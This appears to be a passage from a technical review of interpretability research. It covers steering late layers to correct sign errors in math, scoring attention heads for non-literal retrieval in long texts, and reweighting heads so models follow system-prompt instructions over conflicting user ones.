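To test whether these layers cause the model to write a minus, Agarwal and colleagues changed their outputs while the model ran. They took the difference between the unembedding vectors for minus and plus, adjusted it for the gain in the final normalisation, and scaled it to length 1. Call this direction d. They then replaced a layer's output h with

h − α (h · d) d

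where α is the dose. Since the layer's direct score is proportional to h · d, the change multiplies that score by 1 − α. A dose of 1 removes the layer's push between the two signs, a dose of 2 reverses it, and a dose of 3 reverses and doubles it. The strongest test, at dose 3, therefore goes well beyond removing a habit.

A layer's score should also predict how far the lead moves, as long as later layers don't respond. The last layer is the best place to check this because only the final normalisation comes after it. Phi's last layer, L39, had an average score of 1.16 on held-out determinant errors, so a dose of 3 should lower the lead by 3.47, and the measured drop was 3.55. Llama's last layer, L79, scored 1.72, but a dose of 1 lowered the lead by only 0.86. Self-repair can't explain that shortfall because no layers come after L79.

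For the main test, the researchers applied the change to two late layers at once and counted how often it switched a wrongly written minus to a plus. These are the held-out results at dose 3, next to the share of errors whose lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers:

| Model | Late, determinants | Switched, determinants | Late, integration | Switched, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 72% | 17 of 41 | 70% | 15 of 28 |
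| Mistral | 95% | 39 of 114 | 95% | 39 of 56 |
| Llama | 94% | 42 of 121 | 97% | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen | 80% | 6 of 25 | 100% | 10 of 25 |
| Phi | 97% | 5 of 122 | 100% | 3 of 68 |

The change switched 13 of 14 signs on Llama's integration errors but almost none on Phi, although Phi's errors were among the latest. As a control, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a random direction of the same size. At dose 3, this switched one sign in 923 cases across both batches, so general damage to the model can't account for the results. Changing middle layers also had almost no effect.

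The most important control was to make the same change in correct solutions. These are the counts for determinants from both batches, except that Llama's errors are from the held-out batch only:

| Model | Wrong minus switched | Wrong plus switched | Correct minus switched | Correct plus switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
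| Llama | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Phi | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

In every model except Phi, the change ruined a larger share of the correct minus signs than it fixed of the wrong ones. As expected for a direction that comes from the unembedding vectors of the two signs, it distinguishes minus from plus but not right from wrong. Someone using it to correct Llama's determinants would already need to know which minus signs were wrong.

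This pattern was partly predictable from the comparison of plus and minus cases. Reversing a fixed push towards minus should help a written plus, and the lead of a wrongly written plus grew by 2.44 logits in Qwen and 1.62 in Gemma. Reversing an amplifier should weaken both signs, and in Llama 29 of 68 wrong plus signs changed. But L79 supports a correct plus at least as strongly as a correct minus, with scores of 3.38 and 2.76. The scores alone therefore don't explain why the reversal switched 95% of Llama's correct minus signs and none of its correct plus signs.

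Activation patching gave further evidence that these layers contain no separate signal for an error. Where the model had made an error, the researchers replaced a layer's output with that layer's average output over correct solutions. When those solutions had the same written sign as the error, the replacement fixed only 8 of 189 cases at Llama's L79 and none at L77.

### Removing layers and heads

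Removing one layer's contribution usually did little. On held-out determinant errors, removing the most influential single layer in Qwen lowered the lead by 0.46, while removing five layers together lowered it by 2.52. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. Single layers mattered more in Llama, where removing L79 alone lowered the lead on integration errors by 3.46. Removing five layers lowered it by 7.09, from 14.61 to 7.52, while removing each of 40 random sets of five layers changed it by between −0.96 and +0.69.

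Direct scores predicted the importance of attention heads poorly, with errors in both directions. In Phi, L36H33 scored 2.89 on determinants and 3.99 on integration, more than any MLP layer in that model. But removing it lowered the lead by at most 0.46, and that effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

In Gemma, two heads in layer 60, L60H5 and L60H4, had direct scores of about zero. On the first batch of integration errors, removing L60H5 lowered the lead by 1.01, and removing L60H4 raised it by 1.36. The effects were smaller on the held-out errors, at −0.45 and +0.51. Removing all the heads that supported the written sign lowered the held-out lead by 0.80 and switched 5 of 73 signs, while removing control heads had almost no effect. The heads must work through later MLP layers, a route that direct attribution leaves out, so using the direct scores to choose which heads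 to test would have missed L60H5 and L60H4.

### What the location of a preference predicts

Before analysing the held-out cases, Agarwal and colleagues recorded six predictions for each model, nearly all with a numerical pass mark. They scored 29 of the 30 predictions, and 23 passed. One of the 23, about changing two layers in Llama, was exploratory because they added that test later. Four of the six failures were near-misses in Gemma. The researchers had committed to testing L55 and L58 in that model, but the strongest late layers in the held-out data were L58 and L60.

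One prediction that passed was that changing Phi's layers would switch no more than 10% of its signs. The researchers had set their pass marks using the first batch of cases, where the same change switched only 1 of 51 wrong minus signs in Phi's determinants. The prediction can't have been based on the late peaks, since they would suggest the opposite.

Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons for Phi's resistance. First, its wrong signs lead the right ones by a wide margin, a median of 17.8 logits on determinants compared with about 7 in Llama. Second, about 15 late MLP layers contribute to the sign, and the two tested, L37 and L39, supply only 19% of the MLP layers' positive contributions on determinants and 26% on integration.

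"Plus or minus" states that the size of the lead and its spread across layers don't appear on a map of where the sign is written, and that measuring them requires an intervention. But both are available from an ordinary run, since the size of the lead is the model's logit difference and the direct scores give the spread across layers. The measure that fails to predict Phi's resistance is the depth at which the lead peaks, which doesn't reflect how large the lead is or how many layers produce it.

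A rough calculation with those numbers would have shown that dose 3 was too weak for Phi. The two tested layers have a combined score of about 2.8 on determinants in both Phi and Llama. On errors where the written sign was ahead, the change at dose 3 also lowered the lead by similar amounts, 8.0 logits in Phi and 7.2 in Llama. Dividing the typical lead by the combined score suggests that Llama needs a dose of about 2.5 and Phi needs more than 6. This estimate uses typical values from only two models, and even in Llama the change switched fewer than half of these signs.

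The shifts on integration errors fit the same explanation. Llama's lead averaged 14.6 logits and fell by 20.7 on the wrong minus signs, so nearly all of them switched. Phi's lead averaged 22.0 and fell by 15.1.

Larger doses do change some of Phi's answers. At dose 12, reversing L39 alone switched 29 of 40 integration errors, but that push was larger than any lead in the batch. When the researchers calculated a separate dose for each error from its own lead and measured response, changing both layers switched only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

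Removing Phi's layers had even less effect than reversing them. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the 15 highest-scoring MLP layers with their averages, the lead on determinants fell by only 1.34. Averaging preserves any constant push, and Phi wrote a minus in 86% of its determinant errors, so this test may have left much of the push towards minus in place.

Whether a layer is a stamp (a fixed push) or an amplifier didn't predict how easily the sign would switch either. Llama, the clearest amplifier, had the highest success rate on integration, and Qwen, the clearest stamp, had the second-lowest on both tasks, although Agarwal and colleagues suggest that stamps are easier to counteract.

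A small trial intervention may be a better guide. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared ways of forecasting how a model's behaviour will change when researchers add a direction to its internal values. Knowing where the model represents the relevant information helped little, but the response to a small dose of the direction was the best predictor of the response to other doses. In Phi, a forecast based on dose 1 would have had the right sign but overestimated the size of the effect. At high doses, the lead fell by only about half to two-thirds as much as that forecast implied.

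## Finding retrieval heads in long texts

Many questions about a long text have no natural wrong answer to subtract, unlike a plus sign, which has one obvious alternative. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, from July 2026, therefore compares two parts of the text instead of two words. Gema and colleagues wanted to find retrieval heads, the attention heads that fetch an answer from the prompt.

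### The hidden sentence

Their test material comes from *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text. The needle might be "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower", and the question might ask which character has been to France. The question shares no key words with the needle, so the model has to link the Eiffel Tower to France to find the needle and answer "Yuki". Modarressi and colleagues also avoided names that already occur in the surrounding text, so no other name competes with "Yuki" as "John" does with "Mary".

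The answer, "Yuki", appears in the needle, so a head could still copy it, although Gema and colleagues describe the answer as synthesised from the needle's meaning rather than copied. "Non-literal" therefore describes the link between the question and the needle.

Few heads seem to do this by attending to the name itself and copying it. An earlier method, by Wenhao Wu and colleagues, credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model generates. The best head scores 0.97 on an older test with literal questions but only 0.03 on this one. Heads may instead read the name from a later word in the needle. "Tower" comes after "Yuki", so earlier layers can copy the name to the position of "Tower", where a later head picks it up. The later head's weights couldn't produce "Yuki" from the tower alone, because the name changes from trial to trial.

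### One head and one source position

A head's output at the last position is a sum over all the positions j that it reads from:

output = Σ aⱼ W vⱼ

Here aⱼ is the attention weight that the head gives to position j, vⱼ is the value vector there, and W is the head's output matrix. Taking the dot product with the answer's unembedding vector, u, splits the head's direct score by source position:

score(j) = aⱼ × (u · W vⱼ)

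The attention weight depends on where the head reads, and the term in brackets depends on what it writes. Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower". Head A gives the phrase 0.30 of its attention and would rank first by that measure, but its score is about zero because it writes at right angles to Yuki's unembedding vector. Head B gives the phrase only 0.08 of its attention but scores 1.3, so the term in brackets is about 16.

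### Two parts of the text instead of two words

For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens, the head's final score is

(sum of scores in the needle) − n / (N − n) × (sum of scores in the rest)

The fraction scales the contribution from the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. In an illustrative example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text adds 4.7 to the logit for "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3. Scaling reduces 58.3 to 0.23, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. It counts as a strong retrieval head even though more than 90% of what it adds to "Yuki" comes from outside the needle. Unlike ordinary direct scores, these adjusted scores don't add up to the model's logit.

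Gema and colleagues average the score over every correct answer token the model generates, so the answer can be several tokens long. They leave out trials where the model mostly got the answer wrong, so the method can't directly show why a retrieval failed.

Comparing the needle with the rest removes different confounds from comparing "Yuki" with another name. These four invented heads read a text of 1,000 tokens with a 10-token needle:

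| What the head does | Adds to "Yuki" from the needle | Adds to "Yuki" from the rest | Adds to another name | Needle against rest | "Yuki" against the other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies "Yuki" from the needle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises all names, evenly from the whole text | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises all names, from the needle only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Raises "Yuki", evenly from the whole text | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

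Both comparisons rule out the second head, which makes names more likely regardless of what the text says. The third head may respond to the needle just by predicting some name, and only the wrong-name comparison rules it out. The fourth head has a fixed preference for "Yuki". The needle comparison cancels that preference, but the wrong-name comparison does so only with paired prompts in which the answers are swapped.

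Neither comparison shows whether later layers erase or convert what a head has written. One could exclude both the third and fourth heads by scoring each position with the difference between two names' unembedding vectors, then comparing the needle's score with those of the other positions.

### Ablating the top heads in six models

Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), two Gemma-3 models (12 and 27 billion) and OLMo-3.1 (32 billion). They then ablated the top heads and tested each model on 800 new trials. To ablate a head, they replaced its query vectors with an average, which made it spread its attention roughly evenly, whatever the text contained. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and here reflects how much of the right answer appears, in order, in the output.

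Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads intact. These are its scores after ablating 50 of its 1,152 heads:

| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Logit-contribution scoring | 0.000 |
| Attention only, needle against rest | 0.148 |
| Wu's token matching, on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Wu's token matching, on the same non-literal questions | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of the number of heads. Ablating just the top five heads by logit contribution lowered it to 0.321.

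The attention-only ranking uses the same comparison between the needle and the rest but leaves out what the heads write. It shows that about half of the improvement over token matching, from 0.292 to 0.148, comes from comparing attention in a better way, and the other half from measuring what the heads write.

The size of that second gain depends on the model. Ablating the top 50 heads by logit contribution brought the score close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. Ablating heads by the attention-only ranking left Qwen3-32B at 0.346 and also did less damage in Gemma-3-12B. In Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1, the two methods did about equal damage.

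In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the heads ranked highest by attention alone did more damage than ablating those ranked highest by logit contribution, at both 20 and 50 heads. With 20 heads ablated, the score fell to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for logit contribution. Gema and colleagues suspected that direct scores misjudged heads whose output later layers change, so they added a learned correction for each layer. This closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads. For the first few heads, though, ablating those picked by the uncorrected scores did more damage than either alternative. They conclude that where a head attends indicates its importance in this model better than any of their measures of what it writes.

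Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, also found that ranking heads by what they read and by what they write gives different results. They studied four models that accept several images in a prompt and have to find the one a question refers to. They ranked the heads first by how reliably each attended to the right image, then by how well a small trained network could identify that image from the head's output. The two top-100 lists had only 35 to 47 heads in common.

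Removing heads on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently, while removing heads on only the output list had little more effect than removing random heads. This supports multiplying attention by what a head writes, as logit-contribution scoring does. However, Park and colleagues looked for any information about the image in a head's output, not for a direct effect on an answer's logit.

### Controls

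Ablating heads that were chosen because they raise "Yuki" might be expected to lower it, whether or not those heads perform retrieval. Gema and colleagues tested this by ablating the 50 lowest-ranked heads, which all had negative scores. The models did about as well as they did with random heads ablated. The researchers take a negative score to mean that a head raises the answer mainly from text outside the needle, so they conclude that raising the answer is not enough to make a head important to performance.

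This control is weaker than it looks. In the worked example, the length adjustment divides the contribution from the rest of the text by 249, so that contribution would have to be very large to make a score strongly negative. A head could more easily get a strongly negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, as L10H7 does with names in GPT-2 small, and removing such a head shouldn't harm retrieval anyway.

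The result also depends on the type of ablation. Spreading a head's attention evenly changes its output little if the head already reads widely from the text. A head with altered queries also still writes some output, so Park and colleagues set heads' outputs to zero.

The attention-only ranking is a better answer to the objection because it never uses the answer's unembedding vector, yet ablating the heads it selects also ruins retrieval in several models.

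Other tests checked whether the top heads are important for every task. With these heads ablated, the models could still name a city's country, answer popular factual questions and do simple arithmetic about as well as before. Ablating them also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less severely, so the heads aren't specific to non-literal questions.

Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads on two tests they had not used to choose them. MuSiQue asks questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong asks, for example, where a football is after several people have carried it around. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across the six models and two tests, ablating the heads chosen by logit contribution lowered accuracy the most in only six of twelve cases. On MuSiQue,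 ablating the heads chosen by Wu's token matching lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1.

### A screen before activation patching

Logit-contribution scoring needs only one run of the model per trial, because that run provides the attention weights and value vectors for every head. Activation patching needs a further run for each head. Gema and colleagues estimate that patching takes roughly a hundred times as much compute, and they tried it on only two of the models.

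For patching, they ran each prompt once with the needle intact and once with it removed or scrambled. They copied one head's output from the intact run into the damaged one and measured how much the right answer gained on a wrong one. The wrong answer was whichever other token had the highest logit in the damaged run. This makes it possible to compare a right and a wrong answer even here, though the wrong one comes from the model rather than the text.

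The top ten heads by patching and the top ten by logit contribution shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the rankings are clearly related. But someone who patched only the top ten heads by logit contribution would miss seven or eight of the top ten by patching. A longer list might include more of them, but the comparison covers only the top ten.

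Patching isn't a perfect reference either. It tests one head at a time, so it can miss a head that others back up, and it can give a high rank to a head that only passes information to later heads. Ablating the top 50 heads from each ranking would compare the rankings more fairly.

The direct scores also have the three sources of error that Gema and colleagues list: the final normalisation, later attention heads and later MLP layers. The normalisation may matter more than they suggest, because their formula omits its learned gain as well as its scale. The gain weights each entry of the stream differently, so it could change the ranking of the heads.

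The learned correction for each layer can reduce the errors from normalisation and later heads, since it estimates how later layers usually change a vector. It can't represent an MLP layer that turns something like "the person near the tower" into "Yuki", because that response isn't linear. In Gemma-3-27B, the corrected scores were still concentrated in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 also stood out, which they hadn't before the correction.

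Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 also have the extra normalisation after each attention layer that complicates direct scores in OLMo-3. The published formula omits this step, which might be one reason the results are less consistent in these two families than in Qwen3.

In Gemma-3-12B, logit-contribution scoring ranked several heads in the first layer highly, but patching did not. Later layers may erase what those heads write, or other heads may compensate when researchers test them one at a time. Gema and colleagues couldn't tell which. They therefore claim that the top heads matter as a group, but not that each one is important.

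The method takes little compute to find a group of heads whose removal is likely to break retrieval. It is much less reliable for choosing individual heads to study, and a low score is not a reason to rule out a head.

### Which instruction a head follows

Scores by source position can also compare two instructions in one prompt. A company that deploys a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, which should take priority over the user's messages. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the two sources, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. For each instruction, Zeng added up all the heads' contributions from it to the first token of the reply. The system prompt's total was at least as large as the user's in only 6.52% of prompts.

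This partly restates the model's behaviour, because Zeng scored the token the model was about to write. If the system prompt asks for English, the user asks for French and the reply starts with "Je", the user's instruction will tend to have the higher score. Subtracting the logit of a likely English opening would show more clearly which instruction favours which language.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (July 2026) uses these scores to change the outcome. The method selects every head in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's. In those heads, it multiplies the stored value vectors by 3.5 at the system's instruction and by 0.25 at the user's. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of simple conflicts:

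| Heads changed | Replies that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Selected by direct score | 83.5% |
| Selected by a gradient method | 83.8% |
| All | 83.9% |
| A random half | 58.6% |
| Only those the direct score rejected | 5.4% |

The gradient method also estimates each head's effects through later layers, so including those effects made almost no difference here. But the test was lenient, since changing every head worked just as well. The main benefit of choosing heads was that fewer replies fell into repetition, 0.02% compared with 0.29% when the researchers changed all the heads.
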